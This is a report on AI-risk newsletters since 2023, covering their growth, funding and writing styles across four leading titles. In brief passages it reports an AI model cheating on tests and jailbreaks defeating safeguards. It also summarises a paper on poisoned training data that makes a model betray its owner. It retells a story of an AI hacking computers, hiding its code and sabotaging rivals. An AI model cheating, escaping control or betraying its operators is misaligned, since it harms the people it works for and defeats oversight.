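# AI-risk newsletters and Substack commentary since 2023

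## What AI-risk newsletters are and what existed before 2023

An AI-risk newsletter is an email periodical that regularly covers the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. These range from crimes people commit with today's chatbots to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. Most of the newsletters also appear on the open web. A few existed in the late 2010s and served a small circle of researchers and policy staff. More appeared after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and much of the running commentary on new AI models, laws and accidents now comes out in this form.

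Researchers have published little on how much the genre has grown, who reads it, what tone its writers take, or how often they discuss existing AI models rather than systems that nobody has built. Much of the evidence comes from the newsletters' own archives and from numbers that writers and hosting companies publish about themselves. This evidence is hard to weigh without knowing how a newsletter works.

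### How a newsletter works

A newsletter goes by email to a list of people who signed up for it, without a feed algorithm filtering which issues they receive. The subscriber numbers that writers quote usually include everyone on the list, whether or not they pay or still open the emails.

Writers can run such a list themselves, but many use Substack, a San Francisco company that hosts newsletters, sends the emails and collects payments. According to CJR's *Digital Platforms and Journalistic Careers* (2022), a study of journalists on the platform, Substack started in 2017, leaves writers in control of their lists and archives, and typically takes 10 percent of what readers pay. Writers who leave Substack can therefore take their readers with them, which they can't do with followers on X. The study also counted 2,686 active newsletters in Substack's topic categories in 2021, before ChatGPT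 existed, and found that technology was the largest category. The reason it suggests is that people can write about technology with a computer and an internet connection, while field reporting requires much more.

Each issue usually goes up on the web as well, so outsiders can read and study what subscribers received. In late November 2026, the archive page of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* listed the latest twelve issues, numbers 75 to 86, each with a date, a headline and bylines. A new issue had come out every second Tuesday since 21 July. The web version may differ from the email, though. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, warns his subscribers that he often corrects posts after sending them and that the web version may be more accurate, so many subscribers will have read the uncorrected text.

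Paywalls could also make the archive incomplete for readers who don't pay. Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, explains in its guide *Substack* that readers can follow a writer, which puts the writer's activity in their Substack feed, subscribe for free, which brings the free posts by email, or pay, which adds whatever the writer reserves for paying readers. Writers decide post by post what to reserve. Substack's feature list, *Writing & Publishing*, includes a paywall that writers can place in the middle of a post, so that everyone else sees only the opening. The leading AI-risk newsletters make little use of paywalls. Paying for Mowshowitz's blog buys nothing extra, and he asks people not to do it unless they want to give him money and can afford to. The Center for AI Safety has no paywall. Jack Clark, who writes Import AI, lets paying readers comment and see some essays early.

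Substack also directs readers from one newsletter to others. *Introducing recommendations*, which Substack published when it launched the feature, explained that writers choose newsletters to recommend, and new subscribers see those choices right after signing up. Substack then emails the recommended writer the effect on their subscriber numbers and suggests recommending the other newsletter in return. At first the screen showed at most three newsletters. McKenzie and Monga (2024) announced the end of that limit in *Upgrading Substack's recommendation network* and reported that recommendations and the Substack app together brought in half of all new subscriptions on the platform, but only a quarter of new paid ones. These are Substack's figures about its own product, and they cover newsletters on every subject. If they are roughly right for AI newsletters, some of those newsletters' subscribers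 came for another publication and accepted a recommendation when they signed up.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) recommends four newsletters: ControlAI's, the EU AI Act Newsletter, the ML Safety Newsletter and AI Frontiers. CAIS publishes the last two itself.

Many writers also cross-post, meaning they publish copies of their pieces on other sites. (Substack uses "cross-posting" to mean sharing another writer's post.) Blair, Hiscott and Dan H posted issue 70 of the CAIS newsletter as *Automated Warfare and AI Layoffs* on LessWrong, a forum where people argued about AI risk long before ChatGPT. Mowshowitz keeps a WordPress version of his blog alongside the Substack one and lets anyone reprint his posts if they name him and link back. Copies bring in readers who aren't included in any subscriber count. They can also lead someone counting articles to count the same text more than once, since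 it may appear at three addresses.

### Who writes them

Some organisations publish their own newsletters. CAIS, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, writes its newsletter for people without a technical background and covers model releases and legislation alongside its own work. In issue 77, for instance, the staff noted that a new Meta model had the best score yet on a political manipulation benchmark that CAIS had developed. They ended the issue with links to CAIS's textbook, course and papers.

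Import AI is a practitioner's research digest in which Clark summarises and comments on many recent papers. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Before that he was policy director at OpenAI, and earlier he covered neural networks for Bloomberg. He wants to make a fast-moving field "legible" to many people because he believes that closing gaps in information helps keep society stable. Readers get an insider's judgement of what matters, but his company competes with many of those he writes about.

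Transformer is a journalistic publication edited by Shakeel Hashim, who once worked at the *Economist*. He began it as a private weekly summary for several hundred AI professionals, then opened it to everyone and later turned it into a newsroom with reporters and editors. Its staff start from the stated premise that there is a non-negligible chance that society is close to building AI that will radically reshape it, but they don't claim to know how likely that is or when it might happen. Hashim was also head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a charitable movement that has put a lot of money and people into work on AI risk. Critics of the genre emphasise such connections.

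Mowshowitz is a blogger whose weekly AI update is a very large digest. He starts with what language models are useful for, moves on to everyday harms and the week's new products, and also covers catastrophic and existential risk, which he hopes readers will stay for. He usually publishes five posts a week, and concedes that at that speed he can't check every fact and there will be errors. He now considers himself a journalist, so his kind of newsletter differs from Hashim's more in staff and procedure than in how the writers describe themselves.

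A newsletter about AI risk can also argue that the risk is overblown. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, writes AI Panic on Substack. Freethink's *Nirit Weiss-Blatt* describes her as a former fellow at the University of Southern California. Her posts have titles such as "Panic-as-a-Business is Expanding", and several cover the funding of people who warn of extinction. She complains that the press treats unequal views as equal. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) faults a documentary for presenting the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she introduces as an author of Harry Potter fan fiction. The description is accurate but omits his roughly two decades of writing on the dangers of AI. Weiss-Blatt publishes much less than the digests. Reletter's directory entry, *AI PANIC*, lists 27 issues over about three years, or roughly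 one every six weeks, although it calls the newsletter weekly.

### What existed before ChatGPT

Import AI is the oldest of the five. Its first issue, *GANs, ML bias, and a neural net Benjamin Franklin* (Clark, 2016), went out on 1 August 2016. Clark opened with generative adversarial networks, a technique that trains two neural networks against each other, then covered research from Boston University and Microsoft on sexist associations in the way software represents words. Near the end, he included a Twitter account that used AI to alter faces, among them Benjamin Franklin's. It was a technical newsletter that also covered problems with AI, and Clark wrote it for people who already followed the field.

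The closest predecessor of today's AI-risk newsletters is the Alignment Newsletter, which Rohin Shah started as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Shah summarised new papers on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, and gave his opinion of each. In *Alignment newsletter one year retrospective*, Shah (2019) recalled that the first issue went out on 9 April 2018 to himself and one test recipient, and that a year later he had 889 subscribers and two more writers. The list had grown to over 2,600 by March 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry, but it was still small by magazine standards.

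The *Alignment Newsletter*, the periodical most directly about the dangers of advanced AI, ended in 2022, before the ChatGPT era and in the same year that the wider public began to take an interest. The complete run that Shah posted on LessWrong has 52 regular issues for the first year and reaches number 145 at the third anniversary. Then the pace dropped. Issue 172 is titled "Sorry for the long hiatus!", and the listing of the newsletter's audio podcast dates it to 5 July 2022. Issue 173 was the last.

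Two other newsletters approached AI through policy. Jeffrey Ding, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published weekly translations of Chinese writing on AI in *ChinAI Newsletter*. He published the tenth issue in May 2018 and had passed 70 by 2019. In April 2026 he reached issue 353 and marked the newsletter's eighth year. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *policy.ai*, a bulletin on AI and security policy that Friedland writes. Its oldest listed issues are undated, but their contents, such as a DeepMind program's success at the video game StarCraft, suggest late 2019. Other headlines concern visa denials for researchers, French military strategy and the transfer of technology to China, and none mention extinction.

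One enthusiast's list of recommended newsletters and blogs for people interested in AI governance, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2021, suggests how small the field was. Eleven of its 26 entries have a topic label that mentions AI, and about seven of those deal mainly with AI: ChinAI, the European AI Newsletter, Import AI, policy.ai, the Alignment Newsletter, Politico's AI newsletter and The Ethical Reckoner, which the compiler noted might already have stopped. Only the Alignment Newsletter is labelled "AI Safety". The rest of the list covers general economics, American politics and, to a surprising extent, China. The list reflects one person's taste, and the compiler invited additions, so it may have missed some titles and picked up others later. But the compiler, who followed AI governance mainly through podcasts and, more recently, newsletters, still filled out the list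 with writers who covered AI only occasionally.

### Named models and hypothetical systems

These writers use "AI" to mean different things, sometimes within a single issue. It can refer to a named model, which is a specific model that exists, whether or not the public can use it, or to a hypothetical system that nobody has built. The July 2026 issue of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) newsletter, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, covers both. One item reports a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheats more than any other public model METR has assessed. Another summarises *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China halt the training of new frontier models (the most capable of their time) in 2029, and humanity hands control of its institutions to AIs in 2040.

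Readers can check the two items in different ways. Other testers can run GPT-5.6 Sol to see whether it cheats, and OpenAI can answer its critics, as it did in the same item when it said it had dealt with a set of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) before the public release. The scenario about AI in 2040 can't be tested yet, so readers have to judge whether its assumptions are plausible and its steps follow. It is still useful, because a government that wants a treaty in place by 2029 has to think about systems that don't exist yet. But confidence in one item isn't a reason for confidence in the other.

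An article about a chatbot that deleted a user's files and an article about machines that end civilisation are both "negative coverage", but they make quite different claims. Grouping them together hides this difference from anyone who studies how writers portray AI. A critic like Weiss-Blatt objects mainly to the second kind. The distinction also matters to whether newsletter text can influence later models that train on it, because the text may describe real models or imagined ones.

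A system's name alone doesn't show whether the system exists. Shah gave his issues descriptive titles from issue 54 onward, 120 in all. Four of them name an existing system: GPT-3 (twice), the coding assistant Copilot, and OpenAI Five, which played a video game. A fifth is about how well "GPT-N", a placeholder for some later model, will perform. Titles are weak evidence of what the issues contain, but this one shows that a hypothetical system can be named after a real one.

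The boundary between current and hypothetical AI can be just as hard to find within a single item. In their piece on GPT-5.6, which anyone could use that month, the CAIS staff report that the model gained 16.2 points over its predecessor on an OpenAI index of how much a model can contribute to building its successors. Two sentences later, under the same heading, they discuss hypothetical AI that builds the next generation with no human involvement, and cite experts who say that this would carry a severe risk of losing control.

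## How many newsletters began after ChatGPT

Reading lists suggest that the number of newsletters mainly about AI has grown two- to fourfold since 2021. Nobody keeps a register, so these lists are the best count available. They are rough, because the enthusiasts who compile them for one another don't agree on what counts as a newsletter.

### Three reading lists

The October 2021 list had 26 entries, about seven of them mainly about AI. The next list, posted on the same forum on 1 May 2023, was *List of AI safety newsletters and other resources* (Lizka, 2023). It sorts 20 newsletters under four headings: three on AI safety for a general audience, five more specialised ones, five on AI but not necessarily on safety, and seven on neighbouring subjects such as forecasting and computer security. Lizka kept editing the list after posting it, and it includes Transformer, which didn't open to the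 public until 2024, so it doesn't show exactly which newsletters existed that spring.

The third list is *Media channels*, a page of recommended sources on AISafety.com, a directory for people who want to learn about AI safety. In March 2026 the page had 13 entries labeled "newsletter" and 17 labeled "blog".

The fall in the totals from 26 to 20 to 13 doesn't show that the genre halved, because the 2021 list ranged well beyond AI and AISafety.com classifies as blogs many publications that readers get by email. These include "Daniel Paleka's Newsletter" and Planned Obsolescence, by the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, which the page itself describes as a Substack. The last column of the table is therefore this report's own count. It ignores the compilers' labels and includes every entry whose description suggests that it is mainly about AI.

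| List | All entries | Mainly about AI |
|---|---|---|
| EA Forum list, October 2021 | 26 | about 7 |
| Lizka's list, May 2023 with later additions | 20 | 14 |
| AISafety.com, March 2026 | 13 newsletters and 17 blogs | about 27 |

An increase from seven to 13 is roughly a doubling, and from seven to 27 is nearly a quadrupling. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, since most of the blogs also go out by email. But it doesn't mean that 20 newsletters started after ChatGPT. Mowshowitz's blog is among the 27 and is older than the 2021 list, which didn't include it. A more thorough search would also find more newsletters even if no new ones had started, and the 2021 compiler admitted to having "barely scratched the surface".

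All three compilers missed some newsletters. Neither Lizka's list nor AISafety.com's includes the monthly newsletter of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, although both include the institute's newsletter on the EU AI Act. The monthly newsletter was still active in 2026, with issues on the first of April, May and June. AISafety.com also lacks Clear-Eyed AI, by Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI. When *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc* (Robertson and Elverlin, 2025) announced the AISafety.com page, one commenter named four missing Substacks. Robertson replied that he had added some of them, and three of the four are now listed.

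People who worry about AI risk compiled the two later lists, and neither includes Weiss-Blatt's AI Panic or AI Snake Oil, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt many of the claims people make about AI. *AI 정책 관련 주요 사이트 모음*, a Korean blog post, reproduces the 11 newsletters that Emerging Technology Policy Careers recommends to people who want to work in AI policy. They include AI Snake Oil, Axios AI+ and MIT Technology Review's The Algorithm, and only five of the 11 are on AISafety.com's page. The safety lists therefore undercount newsletters that argue the risk is overblown, and are not a reliable guide to the balance of opinion in the genre.

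These lists also mix different kinds of publication. Lizka included TLDR AI, a daily email about new AI tech. Two of AISafety.com's 13 newsletters only announce events and funding. Three of its 30 entries come from one organisation, the Center for AI Safety, so the number of titles has grown faster than the number of independent publishers.

### First issues

First issues give firmer dates than directories do. They cluster in the first half of 2023.

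| Newsletter | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| AI Roundup | by 24 February 2023 | third issue of a general AI digest |
| Don't Worry About the Vase | late February 2023 | Mowshowitz's first numbered AI update |
| Import AI | about March 2023 | Clark moves an existing newsletter to Substack |
| AI Safety Newsletter | about 11 April 2023 | first issue |
| AI Impacts blog | 17 April 2023 | its staff announce a move to Substack |
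| Navigating AI Risks | by 25 May 2023 | already publishing |
| Transformer | 2024 | Hashim opens a private summary to everyone |
| Transformer | September 2025 | relaunch with a newsroom |
| AI Futures Project, AI Frontiers, Threading the Needle | by March 2026 | on AISafety.com's page |

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, rather than ChatGPT, prompted the earliest of these newsletters. Microsoft added the chatbot, code-named Sydney, to its search engine in February 2023, and in long conversations it became erratic and sometimes hostile. Mowshowitz had written about jailbreaking ChatGPT on the day of its release, but he didn't start a series until *AI #1*, which he wrote because he had a browser window full of tabs about Bing. "A bunch of people who had not previously freaked out are now freaking out," he wrote. *AI Roundup 003* (2023) led with the same story and reported that Microsoft had capped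 chats at five turns a session and 50 a day. None of the three reading lists includes it.

The Center for AI Safety followed in April. Issues 7, 8 and 9 of its newsletter came out a week apart, on 23 May, 30 May and 6 June, so the first would have appeared around 11 April if the earlier issues were also weekly. *AI Safety Newsletter #1* opened with opinion polls, including a YouGov poll in which 46 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race.

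*Import AI* belongs in the table only as a move to Substack, and the date of the move is uncertain. Upcarta's *Import AI*, a page that collects recommendations, includes a message of 7 March 2023 in which another newsletter writer is "pretty stoked" about something Clark has done, apparently the move. Reletter's *Import AI* listed 137 issues on Substack in June 2026. Clark publishes an issue every eight or nine days, so the first would date from the first half of 2023, which is consistent with March but doesn't prove it. By early 2024, at the top of *Import AI 358*, Clark was telling visitors to his old website that the newsletter came out first on Substack.

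AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, had also been blogging before it moved to Substack, where readers could subscribe and get posts as a newsletter (Stewart, 2023). A count based on first Substack posts would include both Import AI and AI Impacts as new in 2023, although Import AI was more than six years old.

Transformer also dates back to about 2023, though it opened to the public later. Hashim wrote in the public launch post that he had already been sending it privately for a year.

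The last row is weaker evidence because March 2026 is only the latest date by which its three publications could have started. They are the AI Futures Project's blog; AI Frontiers, which carries articles by outside experts; and Threading the Needle, Anton Leicht's roughly fortnightly posts on the politics of AI. None of them is on Lizka's list, which suggests they came after the 2023 cluster, though Lizka may have missed them.

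### How much they publish

Counting titles gives a twice-yearly newsletter the same weight as a weekly one. The Center for AI Safety numbers the issues of its newsletter, so its output is easy to follow from year to year.

| Year | Issues | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (from April) | 28 | 9 days |
| 2024 | 17 | 22 days |
| 2025 | 22 | 17 days |
| 2026 (to 24 November) | 19 | 17 days |

The issue numbers match these totals. The Center for AI Safety's index has 28 issues for 2023, the last of them a review of the year. Issue 67 came out on 17 December 2025, so the first issue of 2026 was number 68, and number 86, published on 24 November, was the 19th that year.

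The newsletter began as a weekly and became, on average, roughly fortnightly, though at an uneven pace. The staff slowed most in 2024, to about one issue every three weeks, and were still near that rate in the first half of 2026, when they published seven issues before mid-June. They published 12 from 17 June to 24 November. This faster stretch began with the US government's restrictions on Anthropic's Fable model and continued through the summer's incidents of AI agents attacking real companies. Having more to report may fully explain the faster pace.

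Directories have not kept up with these changes. In late 2025, LessWrong's page for the Center for AI Safety newsletter still described it as weekly. *What are some helpful AI policy resources?*, a guide for newcomers, listed it as "roughly monthly" in May 2026. AISafety.com listed it as "every few weeks", which was about right when its editors last updated the page. An estimate of the genre's output that multiplies titles by stated frequency could be off by a factor of four for this newsletter alone.

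Clark's output hasn't risen with public interest either. He published every Monday from 23 June to 8 September 2025 (issues 417 to 428), then slowed down. Issue 449 is dated 16 March 2026 in a copy of his site on Longterm Wiki, so the next 21 issues took him 27 weeks. That is one every nine days, compared with an average of just under eight days since he started in 2016.

Mowshowitz seems to have skipped hardly any weeks of his AI series since it began in late February 2023. At one post a week, number 170 would fall in late May 2026, and *AI #170* discusses the papal encyclical on AI that came out around then. In the same post he told readers that he now had another project as well.

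Of the four, only Transformer clearly publishes more than it did when it started. Before the relaunch, it was mostly one person sending one email a week. Since then, according to Hashim's relaunch post, it has sent subscribers two emails a week, occasionally three, and published other articles only on its website. Counting emails would therefore understate its growth.

The number of issues is also a poor guide to how much text these writers produce in total, because one of Mowshowitz's weekly updates can be many times as long as a CAIS issue.

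### Newsletters that stopped

On 25 May 2023 Henry Papadatos commented under Lizka's list to suggest Navigating AI Risks, a newsletter on how to govern the dangers of advanced AI. He is also one of its writers, according to Reletter's *Navigating AI Risks*. The newsletter later became the SaferAI Roundup, which offered two or three paper summaries every two weeks. A language model wrote the summaries and the staff lightly edited them. After eight roundups the staff reviewed reader interest, decided that the format "was not bringing that much value to our readers", and stopped. The newsletter had published 31 issues, including the farewell. A year later, Reletter still listed it as "Active" and "Weekly". Reletter claims to cover more than three million newsletters, so its staff probably hadn't read the last issue.

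Lizka took more care and moved five defunct newsletters to a footnote, including the Alignment Newsletter and the ML Safety Newsletter. The ML Safety Newsletter has since come back, on a schedule that AISafety.com's editors describe as "bimonthly-ish", so a compiler can list a newsletter as defunct when it has only paused. Sometimes even subscribers can't tell. The writer of This Week in Responsible AI was "AWOL for months", in his own words, before he sent out a list of his sources to make up for it. In June 2023 one of Lizka's commenters wrote that the newsletter of Apart Research, an AI safety research group, "might be on hiatus".

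Three of the seven AI newsletters from 2021 were still on AISafety.com's page in March 2026: ChinAI, Import AI and policy.ai. Of the 13 that Lizka listed under AI headings, eight were there, if Daniel Paleka's is the same newsletter under a new name. Most of the missing newsletters can't be counted as closed. TLDR AI would be out of place on a safety page even if it still comes out, and the editors may have left out the Centre for the Governance of AI's newsletter because it appears rarely. Of the four 2021 newsletters missing from the page, only the Alignment Newsletter has definitely ended.

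### Substack's own growth

Some of this growth would have happened without new interest in AI, because newsletters in general were multiplying, despite earlier doubts that the boom would last. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, the New York Times asked whether it had already peaked, as CJR recalled in 2025. Meta had just closed its newsletter product, and Substack was cutting the advances it paid to writers.

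Substack's reported number of paid subscriptions kept rising anyway. The company announced one million on 15 November 2021, four times its figure from the previous December, according to Scire (2021). About half a million people held them, since many readers pay for more than one newsletter. The total had passed three million by February 2024, according to Axios, as cited in DMR's *Substack statistics* (2026). CJR reported that it passed five million in March 2025, four months after reaching four million, and that more than 50,000 publications were earning money.

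Substack's growth may have slowed since. In May 2026 Owens noted, in *Is Substack's subscription growth slowing down?*, that the company was still announcing "more than five million" a year later, and he suspected that it would have announced six million if it had reached that number. Louis Nicholls, co-founder of the newsletter company Sparkloop, replied that Substack might be waiting until ten million to make its next announcement. Best Writing's *Substack by the Numbers* (2026) lists nearly 100,000 publications earning money, almost double CJR's figure, but it compiles statistics from other sources and deserves less trust.

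Paid subscriptions on Substack grew fivefold from late 2021 to early 2025, while the number of AI newsletters on the reading lists grew at most fourfold over a somewhat longer period. Because one figure counts purchases and the other counts titles, they can't show whether AI grew faster or slower than the rest of the platform. They do make it hard to attribute all of the increase to ChatGPT. The 2023 cluster of first issues is better evidence of its influence, because several writers started within weeks of one another and the first of them were writing about a chatbot in the news. Substack's paid subscription totals would barely reflect that cluster, since most of these writers publish for free.

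## How four leading newsletters are written, and who pays for them

Most of these writers publish for free, so someone other than the reader usually covers the cost. Critics of the genre think this funding explains what the writers say. That claim is hard to judge without knowing what the money pays for, and four of the leading newsletters use it to produce very different things.

### The Center for AI Safety's newsletter

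The Center for AI Safety starts issues of its AI Safety Newsletter (AISN) with the promise "No technical background required." *AISN #74*, published on 3 June 2026, has three items. Most paragraphs begin with a bold sentence that gives the main point, so a reader can follow an item from the bold text alone. The lead item is about Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, a formal letter on the Church's teaching. Readers learn from its four bold sentences that the Pope wrote about unemployment and AI relationships, that he didn't explicitly mention extinction, that the Church's contacts with tech companies have drawn criticism, and that he may have broken his own advice if an AI wrote parts of the text.

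The sentence about extinction reflects the Center's interests, since the Pope's silence on the subject matters mainly to people who think he should have raised it. Mowshowitz also complained in *AI #170* that the encyclical does not address extinction. The Center's staff add that a Vatican document of January 2025 did discuss superintelligence and the threat to humanity's existence.

The next item summarises one of the Center's own papers, on the risk that AIs will betray the organisations that use them. An adversary could plant text or images with hidden patterns online, and a developer who collects training data from the internet might take them in without noticing. The resulting model could then turn on its owner. The paper argues that because developers can't filter everything, governments and companies that fear betrayal will be slower to hand important work to AIs. The paper calls this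 "deterrence by betrayal". The staff present only the case in favour. They quote no outside critic and don't raise the obvious worry that a government that ignores the threat would end up with weapons somebody else has tampered with, though the paper may deal with this.

The last item is closer to science reporting. An internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about points on a plane. The staff explain the problem in one sentence (how do you arrange the points so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart?) and quote the mathematician Timothy Gowers on why this result was more impressive than earlier ones. In the issue's introduction, they also promised something on the Musk v. Altman trial, but none of the three headlines mentions it. That line was probably left over from a previous issue.

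Some issues have only two items. In the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*, the staff are careful about how much AI affected the November midterm elections. They report a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, but note that more voters cited corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war or immigration enforcement. They are more confident about data centers, because voters opposed them in 44 of the 45 local ballot questions with complete counts. The staff then argue that blocking data centers in some states won't stop AI development, so preventing a catastrophe may require rules on how companies develop AI.

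That conclusion comes from an advocacy group. On its podcast page, the Center describes itself as a nonprofit that does research, trains and recruits safety researchers, and advocates for safety standards. The newsletter has no advertisements, and CAIS tells readers that donors pay for its work but doesn't name them there.

The mixture of news and advocacy is strongest in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*, from 24 November 2026. The lead item covers Anthropic's stock market launch and a public protest against it, the MisAnthropic Statement, which has more than 1,000 signatories. The staff disclose that the Center led the statement, but they also argue its case in the same format they use for news, with a paragraph that begins "Anthropic has accelerated recursive self-improvement, a major risk to humanity." (Recursive self-improvement means AI models building their successors without human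 help.) Skimming readers will have trouble telling the news from the campaign.

### Import AI

Clark writes about research papers, and his write-ups follow roughly the same format: a headline, a one-line teaser between ellipses, short paragraphs with labels such as "What they did" and "Why this matters", and a link to the paper. *Import AI 480*, the November 2026 issue, covered four pieces of work this way and ended with a short story.

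The lead item was about Physical Superintelligence, a start-up whose AI system had proved a conjecture, open since 2008, about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step. Clark then wrote that he thinks the world is in the early stages of "the singularity", by which he means a period when science advances faster than people can make sense of it.

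Clark also covered a knitted glove from Meta that records how hands grip objects, and a 2016 NASA paper on starting an industry on the Moon. The NASA researchers thought 12 to 41 tonnes of equipment would be enough, and Clark worked out that SpaceX's Starship rocket could now deliver that for $1.5 billion to $4.2 billion. The fourth item was about the start-up Core Automation, which trained one model on two computer clusters about 9,000 miles apart. Clark follows this technique, distributed training, because it could let people build powerful AI without a single giant data center.

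The story at the end is part of a regular feature, "Tech Tales". In this one, a machine therapist sees its patients as shapes that it gently resculpts, another machine supervises the therapist, and thousands of people study the supervisor. Clark closed with a list of his inspirations, including therapy and the oversight of automated systems.

Other stories are closer to the usual fears about AI. In *Import AI 457*, Clark wrote as an AI that breaks into computers to make itself more intelligent. It reads "all the literature on distributed training" and hides its code in phone apps. Clark reported on distributed training as news in November, after using it as the AI's means of escape in this story earlier in the year.

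Readers of the email are unlikely to mistake the story for news, since it has its own heading and a note on its sources. In the "Why this matters" paragraphs, Clark's speculation about AI is harder to separate from the research. Clark thought that a rogue AI running on stolen computers might pay people to wear Meta's gloves, though he added that he wasn't endorsing this future. In issue 457 he described fast16, a computer virus more than twenty years old that secretly corrupted engineering calculations, and suggested that a superintelligence could use the same method to stop rivals from being built. The security researchers who analysed the virus were writing about sabotage of weapons programmes, and Clark added the idea about superintelligence.

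Clark is also head of policy at Anthropic, according to his website, where he lists writing science fiction for *Import AI* among his hobbies. He handles the company's dealings with governments, which many of his readers also want to influence. The proof in issue 480 came from a system running an unreleased Anthropic model. Clark quoted the start-up's sentence about this but didn't mention anywhere in the issue that he co-founded Anthropic. In the same month, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to the Center for AI Safety. A story about an Anthropic model making mathematical history is good publicity for the shares, whatever Clark's reasons for choosing it.

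Clark doesn't seem to treat rivals unfairly, at least in these issues. In number 479 he reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first, with a 36 percent pass rate, in a test that also included Anthropic's Claude models. The test measured how well models handle tasks where delay matters, such as buying tickets before they sell out. He also reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents both beat the human record on a research challenge set by another group. Any bias is more likely to be in which papers he picks from the thousands that appear, and readers can't check that from the issues alone.

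### Transformer

Hashim's weekly email is for people who work on AI policy and need to know what happened that week. The 7 August 2026 email, Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, starts with three one-sentence news items, followed by Hashim's opinion piece on the White House's new rules for testing AI models before release.

The government had shown the rules only to the companies that signed up. Going by press reports, Hashim thought the rules were also bad. They cover models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" without clearly defining the term, and they exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also encourage companies to wait until just before release to share a model with the government, which could lead staff to keep using earlier, less safe versions in the meantime. He quoted a sceptic of regulation, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, and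 a supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who both objected to the secrecy. "Both are right," he wrote, and argued that Congress should take over.

A shorter analysis by Veronica Irwin, the newsletter's policy reporter, follows the opinion piece and covers a bill to tax AI and spend the proceeds on jobs. She thought the bill had no chance of passing but was a sign of how the Democratic left would campaign, and she quoted its sponsor, Representative Greg Casar, who had spoken to Transformer. The staff then link to two longer pieces from that week on their website. In one, Celia Ford reports from an influencer training camp run by people in AI safety and considers whether TikTokers can bring the topic of existential risk to a mass audience.

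The rest is a briefing, with a page of quotations from politicians, newspapers and AI company employees, then lists on policy, lobbying, industry, job changes and research, and finally a meme. The policy list has 29 entries, most of them one sentence long, and many summarise reporting by Reuters, Bloomberg or other outlets. The original reporting takes up much less of the email than these lists, but probably more of the staff's time.

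Transformer discloses more about its funding than the other three. It has a staff of six and is published by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, where Hashim is also on the leadership team. Most of its funding comes from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, and Tarbell lists its other donors. The staff say that funders don't choose stories or see them in advance, and they promise to disclose the relationship whenever they report on a funder or interview someone who works for one. The page with these commitments doesn't give the size of the grants.

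This promise covers the funders but not the other organisations they support or the interests of the people the staff quote. Hashim identified Carson, for example, as president of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Carson also co-founded Public First Action, a political group to which Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. His name doesn't appear in an entry about the group's endorsements further down in the same email. Hashim didn't break his own rule, and policy staff in Washington would know about the connection, but other readers would have to find it for themselves.

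### Don't Worry About the Vase

Mowshowitz's weekly update is by far the longest of the four, and it has a table of contents to guide readers. *AI #175*, from July 2026, opens with a few paragraphs on the return of Anthropic's Fable after the US government's restrictions, an episode he considered "a fiasco". The table of contents comes next, with 32 headings, each with a short comment or joke.

Many of the headings in Don't Worry About the Vase recur from week to week. Fourteen appear word for word in the contents lists of issues 153, 170 and 175, which span January to July. "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility", on everyday uses, comes first in all three. Sections on product upgrades, test scores, jobs ("They Took Our Jobs"), investment and computer chips follow. "Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence is Difficult" is near the end. Issue 170 also has "People Are Worried About AI Killing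 Everyone", followed by a heading for people who are not as worried. All three issues end with jokes under "The Lighter Side". Regular readers know where to find what they want, and Zvi Mowshowitz puts what he considers unusually important in bold.

Much of the text in Mowshowitz's *AI #153* is by other people, whose arguments he quotes and then answers throughout the issue. Under the first heading, for instance, an exchange on whether programmers will miss writing code by hand has about 120 words from three people, two of whom work at OpenAI, and about 40 from Mowshowitz. He compares programming to having to finish a jigsaw puzzle before you can get anything done.

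Mowshowitz sometimes edits quotations. He fixes typos, shortens passages and moves paragraph breaks, usually without marking the changes, and he advises readers to check the original where it matters. He also lets sources take a remark off the record after making it, which he admits is not normal journalistic practice. AI researchers' own posts are therefore a better source for what they said.

Mowshowitz covers important model releases outside his weekly update, in posts that are his most detailed writing on any one model. Between 9 and 22 April 2026 he published six posts on two Anthropic models, three on Claude Mythos and three on Opus 4.7. They covered safety documents, cybersecurity, capabilities and whether the models might have welfare that deserves concern. He now has an AI check his finished drafts for typos, errors and weak arguments, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your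 Poison*, the notes to a podcast interview from August 2026. He said he would write everything himself even if a model could do it, because writing is how he thinks.

His income includes voluntary payments from readers and consulting fees. He charges $1,000 an hour, with a two-hour minimum, or $500 for non-commercial projects he approves of. Clients can use those hours to have him write a post, but he doesn't explain on the page listing these rates whether the post would appear on his own blog or carry a label.

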